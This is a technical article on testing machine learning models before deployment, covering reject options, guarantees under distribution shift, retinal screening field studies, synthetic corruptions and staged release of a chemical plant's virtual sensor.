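Declining to predict on some images reduced errors far more than the choice of method did. Predicting on all 10,000 test images produced 679 errors. At 70 per cent coverage, SelectiveNet made about 22 errors on the 7,000 accepted images, and the simple threshold made about 29.

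Developers have to check coverage on new data too. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 70 per cent coverage using only the training set, the simple threshold accepted 60 per cent of the test images and SelectiveNet accepted 77 per cent. They corrected this by resetting the threshold on separate images. These images didn't need labels, because coverage doesn't depend on the right answers.

A forecasting system can decide whether to decline before it makes a forecast. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model trained to predict how large the next error would be compared with other errors on the same series. Its inputs were features of the recent values, such as trend and seasonality. On later forecasts from the same collection of series, the rank correlation between predicted and actual error was between 0.71 and 0.90,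 where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation was lower on other collections, but further training on 30 per cent of the new data recovered much of the loss.

Inácio and colleagues argue that the width of a prediction interval is a poor basis for declining to predict, because a wide interval does not always come with a large error. Their own score ranks errors within each series, so it can identify the worst forecasts but not whether they are accurate enough to use. A plant would have to add an error limit in its own units. The test series were monthly and quarterly, and sensor readings that arrive every few minutes may behave differently.

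### Uncertain answers and unfamiliar inputs

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining to predict. In ambiguity rejection, the model declines because the inputs do not determine the answer. For example, if the feed contains an impurity that no sensor measures, the same twenty readings can occur with any concentration from 9 to 12 per cent, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. In novelty rejection, the model declines because the input is too different from the training data, for example when a broken flow meter reports 460 cubic metres an hour but every flow in training was below 50. Without the option to decline, the model may give a very confident answer for such an input with no data to support it.

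Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a filter examining only the inputs is mainly useful for detecting novelty, because it can only compare a record with the training data. Engineers can add such a filter to any existing model. To detect ambiguity, the system also needs information from the predictor, such as its confidence.

Filtering by confidence gives weak protection against errors on unfamiliar data. In Abbassi and colleagues' bottle factory, the confidence filter accepted 96 per cent of the pictures in both validation and production, but the error rate among accepted pictures rose from 4 per cent in validation to 32 per cent in production. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong. Used alone, the filter for unfamiliar pictures discarded 59 per cent of the production pictures, and the model had classified more than half of the discarded pictures correctly.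 *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares confidence with distance from the training data for image classification, and also combines the two. Readings from a flow meter stuck near its average can pass both checks, because they resemble the training data and the model may make its prediction with high confidence.

### When a guarantee on accepted cases holds

A plant may want a guarantee that no more than a set share of the accepted answers are wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) writes this as

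$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y \ne Y \mid \hat P > \theta) \le \alpha,$$

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the right answer, P̂ the confidence, θ the threshold and α the highest error rate allowed.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to obtain such a guarantee. Engineers fix the model, the confidence score and the threshold. They then label a fresh, independent sample from the same source as the future cases, count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate. If the limit is no higher than α, they can give the guarantee at the chosen confidence level. Engineers who try several thresholds on one sample need a stricter limit. *ShiftGuard* fixes the list of thresholds beforehand and corrects for the number of thresholds on it.

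Twenty-nine accepted cases without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model's error rate is at most 10 per cent. A model with a true error rate of 5 per cent will make some errors, and Priye and colleagues calculate that it needs 179 accepted cases for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A plant that wants a separate guarantee for each of fifty products, all valid together, needs 450 accepted cases per product if the true error rate is 5 per cent, and 13,407 if it is 9 per cent.

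The guarantee fails under distribution shift because the labelled sample no longer represents the cases the system will receive. Priye and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorts users' requests. When 30 per cent of the requests were outside the classifier's scope, only 75.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, against a target of 90 per cent. Correcting for the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5 per cent but lowered coverage to 45.5 per cent.

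Changes in the right answers for the same inputs were harder to repair, because they cannot be detected from the inputs alone. With a 5 per cent shift, new labels restored the target but roughly halved coverage. With a 10 per cent shift, the recalibrated system declined every case. Under shift, confidence also becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes classifiers under shift as "over-confidently wrong". Its tests include cancer images from a hospital system absent from training.

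*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) limits the error for each class separately, such as good and defective parts. Like sensitivity and specificity, these limits don't depend on how common defects are, but they can fail when a new kind of defect appears.

Unlabelled inputs from the new source can also help. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a framework in which the system uses them to identify where it can't rely on the old data, and declines to predict there. The framework is meant to keep both errors on new data and refusals on old data low. It doesn't limit refusals on new data, so a system could meet both goals and still decline too often to be of much use after the shift.

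### Scoring a system that declines

Suppose a model inspects 1,000 parts from photographs, and 200 of the photographs are unusable. Its error rate is 2 per cent on usable photographs and 40 per cent on unusable ones, so it makes 16 + 80 = 96 errors, an overall error rate of 9.6 per cent. The developers add a filter that removes 90 per cent of the unusable photographs and 5 per cent of the usable ones. This leaves 20 unusable and 760 usable photographs, on which the model makes about 8 + 15 = 23 errors. The error rate falls to 3.0 per cent, although the model has not changed.

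The table also shows what happens if the share of unusable photographs doubles while the model and the filter stay the same.

| Result for 1,000 photographs | 200 unusable | 400 unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Error without the filter | 9.6% | 17.2% |
| Error on accepted photographs | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Coverage | 78% | 61% |
| Correct answers | 757 | 583 |
| Wrong answers | 23 | 27 |
| No answer | 220 | 390 |

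Reporting only the fall in error from 9.6 to 3.0 per cent leaves out the 220 parts that received no prediction, 147 of which the model would have classified correctly. If the unusable share doubles, the error on accepted photographs rises by only 1.5 percentage points, but inspectors have to examine 77 per cent more parts. Plants therefore need to track coverage as well as error when the model is in use.

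The filter's value depends on how much the declined cases cost to inspect. With 200 unusable photographs and 50 euros per wrong verdict, errors cost 4,800 euros without the filter. With the filter and inspections at 2 euros each, errors and inspections together cost 1,600 euros. At 20 euros per inspection, the total rises to 5,560 euros, which is more than the plant would lose without the filter. The filter saves money if an inspection costs less than about a third as much as an error.

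Testers can judge a filter by comparing it with random and perfect selection at the same coverage, as Inácio and colleagues do for forecasts. Declining 220 photographs at random would leave the error rate at 9.6 per cent, while a perfect choice of 220 would remove all 96 errors. To compare two systems with different coverage, testers need their whole risk–coverage curves, because almost any model can reach a low error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

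*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested two programs that screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. One, IDx-DR, rejected the images of 25.5 per cent of the patients because of their quality. Another 7.8 per cent had no images or an incomplete set. Among patients with a result, the program detected 90.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease. This falls to 52.7 per cent if patients without a result are counted as missed.

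The published figures imply that 313 patients had more than mild disease. IDx-DR found 165 of them, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. About 42 per cent of these patients had no result, compared with 31 per cent of the others, so the people who most needed a result were less likely to get one.

If everyone without a result goes to an eye doctor, IDx-DR overlooks only 18 patients, so neither 90.2 nor 52.7 per cent describes the screening well. But it would send 900 patients to a doctor, 571 of them only because they had no result. The other program, RetCAD, gives a score even for poor images. With a lower threshold for referral, it would send 766 patients and, like IDx-DR, miss two severe cases. The researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD's advantage may be smaller with others.

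Many studies leave refused images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies did this.

### Refused images in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, the Thai field study by Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), shows how a model's refusals to predict can disrupt the work around it. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's program for diabetic eye disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The program was over 90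 per cent accurate in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

To protect this accuracy, the developers had set the program to refuse images below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program refused more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking and editing images. They were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a refused image and thought the extra appointment unnecessary. Google's team then began planning changes with local staff, such as letting trained nurses decide borderline cases and adapting the model to poorer images.

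*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger Thai study, followed 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program found 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the images. The screening referred 31.5 per cent of patients, but this figure includes referrals for disease, poor vision and unreadable images, so it does not show how many patients travelled because of a bad photograph. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

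By 2025, the program had screened more than 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4,537 images taken there. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye and, if all are unreadable, widen the pupils with drops and try again. Patients with an unreadable eye see a specialist. The program still rejected 20.9 per cent of the sampled images, while specialists considered 13.1 per cent unreadable. At least 351 of the 947 rejected images were therefore ones that specialists could read. The program rejected 32.5 per cent of images from people over 60 and 14.9 per cent from younger people.

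Google's developers chose the strict setting to give the diagnostic model better images, and Brant and colleagues note that each hospital could adjust it. Every patient in the sample who had severe disease and a readable image got a referral. The right setting depends on how many unnecessary appointments a hospital can handle.

A filter can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study of another program in India, human graders could not read the images of 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The program rejected only four of these 50 and graded the other 46.

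## How far the results carry over to production

Suppose the virtual sensor has passed both tests. Its error was low on the sixth charge of catalyst and grew only a little when the tester simulated faults on each channel. The plant's managers want to know whether it will work next year, when the catalyst, feed and faults will differ somewhat from those in the tests.

A failed test is more conclusive than a pass. If a flow meter that sticks for an hour moves the estimate by five points, and the plant's flow meters do sometimes stick, the engineers have found a real weakness, however many other faults the model withstands. A pass applies only to the conditions the engineers tested. Windmann and colleagues say that low degradation on their benchmark supports robustness only within the scenarios they evaluated. They add that their scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits,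 partly because the same severity can mean different physical errors on different kinds of sensor.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

The best evidence that a good score carries over comes from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and scored them on held-out data from the training source and on shifted data, which came from a different source. In most cases, models that did better on the familiar data also did better on the shifted data. The relation was close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0 and 100 per cent:

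$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + b,$$

where A is accuracy and Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on the stretched scale, that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A second collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
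| ImageNet photographs | The new test set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The ranking of models carries over to production better than their scores do. For example, if probit-transformed accuracy is 0.5 lower on shifted data than on familiar data, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data gets 87.4 per cent on shifted data, and one with 98 per cent gets 94.0 per cent. A buyer would be right to pick the second model, but its error rate would be 6 per cent, three times the 2 per cent measured in the test.

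Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including artificial random noise, the image test most like a sensor fault. Another was detecting tumours in tissue from a hospital absent from training, where staff stain and photograph the samples differently. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. A second plant with different instruments may be more like the new hospital than like a second set of photographs. In the sensor benchmarks, too, the most accurate model on clean data often did not have the lowest error under faults.

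A strong overall correlation can also hide groups of cases on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the new ones had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which the correlation reversed and found a subset of 55,000 where it was −0.60. This subset contained a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

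Two such results are compatible if the better models are much more accurate on a few images and slightly less accurate on many. If one model is 10 points more accurate than another on 23 per cent of the images and 2 points less accurate on the rest, it is about 0.8 points more accurate overall.

The researchers looked for the reversal on purpose, but they chose the images with one group of models and checked the result with another, so the reversal is not an accident of particular models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The reversed subset made up about half of a set of online comments, a quarter of the wildlife photographs and only 6 per cent of a set of sketches.

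In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of new data. The correlations support only the claim that models with better average performance tended to do worse on those subsets. For the virtual sensor, the engineers can at least report the error separately for start-ups, upsets and each charge of catalyst, and compare the candidate models within each group.

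The choice of test sets may also have made the overall relation look stronger than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular test sets lack the shifts that would expose a model's shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They recommend using data from before and after an outside event, such as a pandemic, that broke these patterns. A chemical plant's archive may cover similar events, such as a change of supplier or control settings.

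### Artificial and natural shifts

A simulated fault is an artificial shift, because the tester makes it by altering existing records. A natural shift comes from unaltered records of a different situation. Testers use artificial shifts because they are easy to make, and hope that a model robust to them will also be robust to natural ones.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked this hope with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so the researchers first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve β that gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with a given ordinary accuracy, and defined effective robustness as

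$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(A_{\text{familiar}}(f)).$$

If standard models with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy usually get 70 per cent on the shifted images, a model with the same ordinary accuracy that gets 72 per cent on them has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Most defences that worked against artificial corruptions gave little or no protection against natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but in the best case it reduced the loss of accuracy on the new test set only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

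Effective robustness can mislead in the same way as the degradation ratio. On difficult video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same type of network without that training.

The choice of artificial corruptions matters. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, placing two together if training on them had similar effects on robustness to all the others. They then drew thousands of random test suites and used 21 models to measure how well the loss of accuracy on each suite predicted the loss on five natural test sets.

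| Test suite | Corruptions | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 6 | 0.668 |
| Three groups | 6 | 0.694 |
| All six groups | 6 | 0.716 |
| All six groups | 12 | 0.740 |
| All six groups | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C, a widely used suite | 15 | 0.702 |

Suites predicted natural losses better when they were larger or covered more groups. When a suite of twelve corruptions had many from one group and few from the others, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. These differences are modest, and the new ImageNet test set was an exception, since ImageNet-C predicted losses on it better than the balanced suites did.

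ImageNet-C's correlation with that test set was 0.857, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported for corruptions. But the two studies used different models, and Laugros and colleagues compared raw losses of accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues first adjusted for each model's accuracy on ordinary data. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that a defence against artificial corruptions will help with natural shifts.

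Sensor testers can still apply the idea of balance. A suite with noise, spikes, offsets and drift but no stuck channels or timing errors may measure one kind of robustness four times. To find out whether it does, the tester can train a model on one fault and check how much this helps with each of the others.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, both on ordinary images with fifteen artificial corruptions and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759. For snow alone it was 0.867, although the artificial snow looks different from real snow to people. The correlation was 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial changes of brightness and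 real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

The researchers conclude that artificial corruptions can replace real ones for comparing models. But they used raw scores, so part of the correlation may only reflect that some models are better on all images. Artificial corruptions can still help a buyer choose between finished models. Taori and colleagues had earlier studied a different question, and a developer who has trained a model to withstand artificial fog still has little reason to expect a gain in real fog.

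All these studies concern images, and researchers have done much less to compare simulated with recorded sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues call for field studies that check whether models rank the same when real faults replace simulated ones. In one of their experiments, missing or stuck readings did the most damage to all seven forecasters when they had to predict all seven channels of the transformer station 96 hours ahead. On the same data, wrong values, such as noise, did the most damage to all seven forecasters when they had to predict only the oil temperature. A plant that tests for the worst fault in a published benchmark may therefore miss the one that would do the most damage to its own forecasts.

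### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with almost equal held-out scores. Developers then cannot distinguish the models by their test scores, and which one they get depends on chance.

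Suppose channels 5 and 6 are thermometers on the same pipe and have always given the same reading. In a linear virtual sensor, their weights must add up to 0.1 percentage points per degree, but any split of that sum fits the archived data equally well. The table shows three models that give identical estimates on every training, validation and test record, and how much each model's estimate changes when the thermometer on channel 5 drifts by 4 degrees.

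| Weight on channel 5 | Weight on channel 6 | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.0 points |

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a real linear model, which predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants fall into clusters that almost always occur together, so the researchers could build 1,000 versions of the model, each using a different selection of variants from these clusters. The versions did about equally well on British participants. Their scores on participants from other backgrounds varied much more, and the rank correlation between the scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

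In neural networks, the random numbers used to start training are enough to cause such differences. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in these numbers. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so two copies could easily differ by five points or more. On brightened pictures, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

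They also trained ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the familiar ones. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not explain the extra variation.

Sensor forecasts may depend less on chance. When Windmann and colleagues repeated their model search and training twice, the worst-fault ratio stayed within a range of 0.118 for 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For a ratio of about 1.2, a difference of 0.118 changes the root-mean-square error under the fault by roughly 5 per cent. However, the ratios are averaged over channels and severities, so they could hide larger differences on a single channel.

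A fault test therefore covers only the copy that was tested. If engineers retrain the virtual sensor every month, they need to repeat the fault test each time, even if the held-out error has not changed. A single good result on shifted data can also be luck. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train models that have similar ordinary scores but behave differently elsewhere, and warns that high performance on shifted data does not guarantee reliability.

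Engineers can use disagreement between copies as a warning. Pairs of copies in the ImageNet experiment disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary pictures and on 50.9 per cent of pictures showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and surroundings. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examines methods that predict accuracy on shifted data without labels. For one based on agreement between models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.926 on one shifted image dataset and 0.979 on another. At the chemical plant, a rise in disagreement would show up hours before the laboratory results. However, the method can miss a stuck meter, because copies that all rely on it can agree on a wrong estimate.

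### Several faults and a changing process

Windmann and colleagues simulate one fault at a time and leave combinations for later work. In a plant with many sensors, simultaneous faults are common. If each of twenty channels is independently faulty 2 per cent of the time, at least one is faulty in 33 per cent of hours and at least two are faulty in 6 per cent. Single-fault tests would then leave out nearly one in five of the hours with a fault.

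In a linear model, the effects of several faults add up. Two drifting sensors that each shift the estimate by 0.15 percentage points stay within a tolerance of 0.2 when tested separately but exceed it together. In other models, the combined effect can be much larger than the sum, because the second fault may remove the channel that was compensating for the first.

Fault tests also leave out changes in the process. Suppose the plant starts making a new product, for which the same temperatures and flows correspond to a concentration one point lower than before. All twenty sensors work and every reading stays within its usual range, but the model's estimate is one point too high. The held-out test did not include the new product, and the fault test changed only the readings.

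Training for robustness can even make such changes harder to follow. If a model has learned to treat a sudden jump on channel 9 as a broken meter, it may also respond too little when the flow really jumps. This behaviour scores well in a fault test, because the correct answer in the test never changes. The engineers can check for this problem by scoring the model on past changes of feed or product, when the readings and the concentration moved together.

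### When the estimate steers the plant

In both tests, the model's estimates have no effect on the data. In the plant, a controller may use the estimates to adjust a valve, which changes the concentration and later readings. An error can then grow, shrink or go unnoticed.

Suppose the target concentration is 10 per cent and the controller corrects the process once an hour. With c for the true concentration and ĉ for the estimate, let

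$$c_{t+1} = c_t + 0.5\,(10 - \hat c_t).$$

The table compares three faulty estimates. In the archive, the true concentration always stayed within 0.5 points of the target because the operators controlled it by other means.

| Estimate | Error on archived data | Effect when it controls the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 0.3 (root mean square) | The concentration varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.17 |
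| Always 0.3 too high | 0.3 | The concentration settles at 9.7 |
| Stuck at 9.8 | At most 0.7 | The concentration rises by 0.1 every hour and reaches 11.2 after twelve hours |

The first two estimates are equally bad on archived data, but the controller averages out much of the random error and none of the constant error. With the constant error, the display settles at exactly 10, so the process appears to the operators to be on target. The stuck estimate looks tolerable in the archive because the concentration there never moved far from 9.8. In the plant, it would make the controller keep raising the concentration until a laboratory result revealed the problem.

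Using the model's estimates for control can also remove a pattern the model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that had learned to use the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. This worked on archived photographs, but a program that helps doctors decide which spots are suspicious has to work before anyone has marked them. The virtual sensor could rely on the position of a steam valve in the same way. If operators used to open the valve whenever the laboratory reported a low concentration, the valve position helps predict the concentration in the archived data. Once the model's own estimate controls the valve, the position no longer contains separate information from the laboratory.

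Good control makes later data less informative as well. Suppose the true concentration used to vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and now varies by only 0.1, and that the laboratory's random error is also 0.1. Measured against laboratory values, a model that always predicts the average would have had a root-mean-square error of 0.51 before and would have 0.14 now, while a perfect model would still have 0.10. Engineers would struggle to tell a good model from a useless one on the new data, and a model retrained only on them would learn little about larger deviations.

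Testing these effects requires a simulator of the process or a controlled trial, such as the Lexus experiment by Brandt and colleagues, in which the network's errors affected the data it received next.

### Test scores and field scores

Few published studies measure the same industrial model before and after installation. Abbassi and colleagues did so at two factories. For the popsicle sticks, the F1 score fell from 93.2 per cent on the validation pictures to 45.8 per cent on recent production pictures, though a different mix of pictures may account for some of the drop.

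The bottle model also did much worse in production, partly because a new kind of defect appeared. Neither a held-out test on the old pictures nor a test on dimmed or blurred copies of them would have included that defect. The study was designed to repair models that had already deteriorated, so it cannot show how often models deteriorate.

Roop Mahajan of Virginia Tech, who worked on AI-driven process control at Bell Labs, describes the same problem without giving figures. In Express Computer's *Why AI that works in the lab fails on the factory floor*, Mahajan lists ageing sensors, drifting equipment, changes of operator and variable raw materials as reasons accurate models fail in production. Mahajan proposes building physical limits into the network, which should prevent mistakes such as the negative pressures that one of the vacuum-furnace models predicted. The article also claims that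 imperfect and shifting conditions end most industrial AI deployments within a year, but offers no data for this.

The clearest example of a test result that held up in practice is Google's program for diabetic eye disease, which scored above 90 per cent both in the laboratory and in the larger Thai study, although the two figures measure slightly different things. But its accuracy on readable images was a poor guide to how well the screening would work, because the program rejected so many images in the earlier field study.

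## Deciding whether the model is ready to deploy

A supplier offers the chemical plant a virtual sensor that estimates the product's concentration and raises an alarm when the estimate is outside the limits. The supplier claims, "On unseen data accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% with 30% of the data unusable, so the system is robust enough for industry."

The claim is invented but typical. *Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models* (Tripathi, Muhr and colleagues, 2020), a review of machine learning in manufacturing, defines a model as robust if it predicts as well on new, possibly noisy data as it did before. This definition combines the two tests and doesn't specify which kind of noise the model must withstand. According to the review, models built this way perform poorly on heavily corrupted data.

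### Taking the claim apart

The supplier tells the plant's engineers that it built the model using only data from the first five charges of catalyst, then tested it on 1,000 laboratory samples from the sixth. The unseen data therefore come from a later period and a new charge at the same plant, which makes the split demanding, with no obvious leakage. But the test covers a single charge, and only 50 of the samples were off-specification (outside the limits). Those 50 came from 20 separate upsets.

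The supplier made the test data partly unusable by deleting 30 per cent of the individual readings at random. The model's two-hour input window holds 24 readings from each channel. The chance that a given channel loses all 24 is 0.3²⁴, or about 3 in 10 trillion, so in practice the test never included a dead sensor. A network fault that cut off six of the twenty channels would also make 30 per cent of the data unusable, but could do far more harm. The supplier had trained the model on the same random deletions, so the result is weak evidence about any other fault. Nobody tested the model with a stuck channel, the fault that did the most damage to virtual sensors in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues.

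The supplier also left refusals out of the score. The system gave no answer for 100 of the damaged samples, and its accuracy of 94 per cent covers only the other 900.

Even a complete accuracy figure would be of little use here, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right 95 per cent of the time. The table compares the model with the operators' present rule, which is to assume that the latest laboratory result still holds. That rule misses the first sample of each upset and gives a false alarm after each upset ends. A missed off-specification sample costs 5,000 euros in reprocessed product. A false alarm or a missing answer costs 200 euros for an urgent laboratory analysis.

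| Result for 1,000 samples | Present rule | Model, intact readings | Model, 30% of readings deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-specification samples detected | 30 | 40 | 16 |
| Off-specification samples missed | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| False alarms | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on answered samples | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Cost in euros | 104,000 | 56,000 | 146,000 |

With intact readings, the model has the same accuracy as the present rule, but its errors cost about half as much. With the deletions, its accuracy falls by two points, and it detects 16 off-specification samples instead of 40. The plant would then pay more than it does without the model.

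The strongest claim the evidence supports is this: "In one later charge of catalyst at this plant, the model detected 40 of 50 off-specification samples and raised 30 false alarms. When we deleted 30 per cent of the readings at random, as we had in training, it detected 16 of them, missed 24 and gave no answer for 10. It also raised 30 false alarms and gave no answer for 90 good samples. We have not tested dead, stuck or drifting sensors, or any other plant."

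### Setting acceptance limits

The engineers should write down what the model must achieve before they see its results. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose limits that it happens to meet.

The main limit can come from the cost of errors. Let q with the subscript k be the share of operating time that the plant spends in condition k, such as "all sensors working" or "flow meter stuck". Let c with the same subscript be the cost of the model's errors and refusals in that condition, and let c₀ be the cost under the present rule. The model reduces the cost if

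$$\sum_k q_k c_k < c_0.$$

The plant's failure records show how often readings are missing. If readings are as patchy as in the supplier's test 10 per cent of the time and intact otherwise, the average cost is 0.9 × 56,000 + 0.1 × 146,000 = 65,000 euros per 1,000 samples, well below the 104,000 euros under the present rule. The plant can lower the average to 60,800 euros by counting the missing readings and returning to the present rule whenever there are too many. A fault that software can reliably detect therefore need not prevent release. Counting missing readings may not reveal a stuck or drifting meter, so the model has to stay within the limits under those faults.

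A rare but serious failure can also have little effect on the average cost. If a stuck flow meter stopped the model from raising any alarms, the cost would be 250,000 euros per 1,000 samples. But if this happened only 1 per cent of the time, the average would rise by about 2,000 euros. The engineers therefore need a separate limit for each fault and channel, like the earlier requirement that no stuck channel move the estimate by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a wrong estimate could injure somebody, they should not weigh that risk against savings on reprocessing. They need protection that works without the model, such as a relief valve or an independent shutdown system.

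The limits must also allow for chance. The model missed 10 of 50 off-specification samples, so its true miss rate could be as high as 32 per cent, even if the samples were independent. At that rate, its errors on intact data would cost 86,000 euros, still less than the present rule costs. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 50 samples came from only 20 upsets.

Some limits concern matters other than error, such as how quickly an estimate must arrive and how often the system may decline to give one. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) drew up 149 criteria for general-purpose models that control robots, including safety, response time and the cost of integration. They assessed 324 models, and even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped to make the 48,276 judgements under deliberately cautious rules, so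 some models may be more mature than their ratings suggest. Few plants need this many criteria for a virtual sensor, but the survey illustrates that a good benchmark score leaves out many requirements for industrial use.

### Replaying faults and running in the background

Once a model meets its limits on held-out and artificially damaged data, the engineers can replay recorded faults through the plant's software. They feed in each reading with its original timing, including any delay. The recordings include real faults in which several channels failed together and instruments restarted partway through. The engineers can therefore check whether the software fills gaps correctly and switches to the existing rule when it should, which a test of the model alone would not show.

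Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends a suite of a few hundred difficult cases, assembled by people who know where the system breaks and expanded after every incident in production. Pandey bases this advice on almost two decades of experience with such systems but gives no data on how well it works. A replay also can't include a fault that the plant has never had.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the model receives live data but nobody acts on its output. The engineers learn whether readings arrive in time, how often the system withholds an estimate and how well it performs with the current feed and catalyst. Operators should not see the estimates yet, because if they adjusted the process in response, they would change the laboratory results the engineers need to check the model.

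A short shadow run is better at exposing large problems than at confirming the miss rate. At six laboratory samples a day, a month provides 180, and about nine of those would be off-specification. Even if the model detected all nine, its true miss rate could be as high as 28 per cent. The engineers can extend the run until it has covered enough upsets, or accept that most of the evidence on misses will come from the archive.

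### Releasing in stages

Pandey recommends following shadow mode with a canary release, in which the new model handles a small share of the traffic and the system automatically reverts to the old one if results worsen. A plant with one reactor can limit what the model influences instead, since it can't split traffic as a website does. At first, operators receive the model's estimates as advice, during shifts when a specialist is present. Later, the controller may use the estimates to move a valve within a narrow range, which engineers widen if the model performs well.

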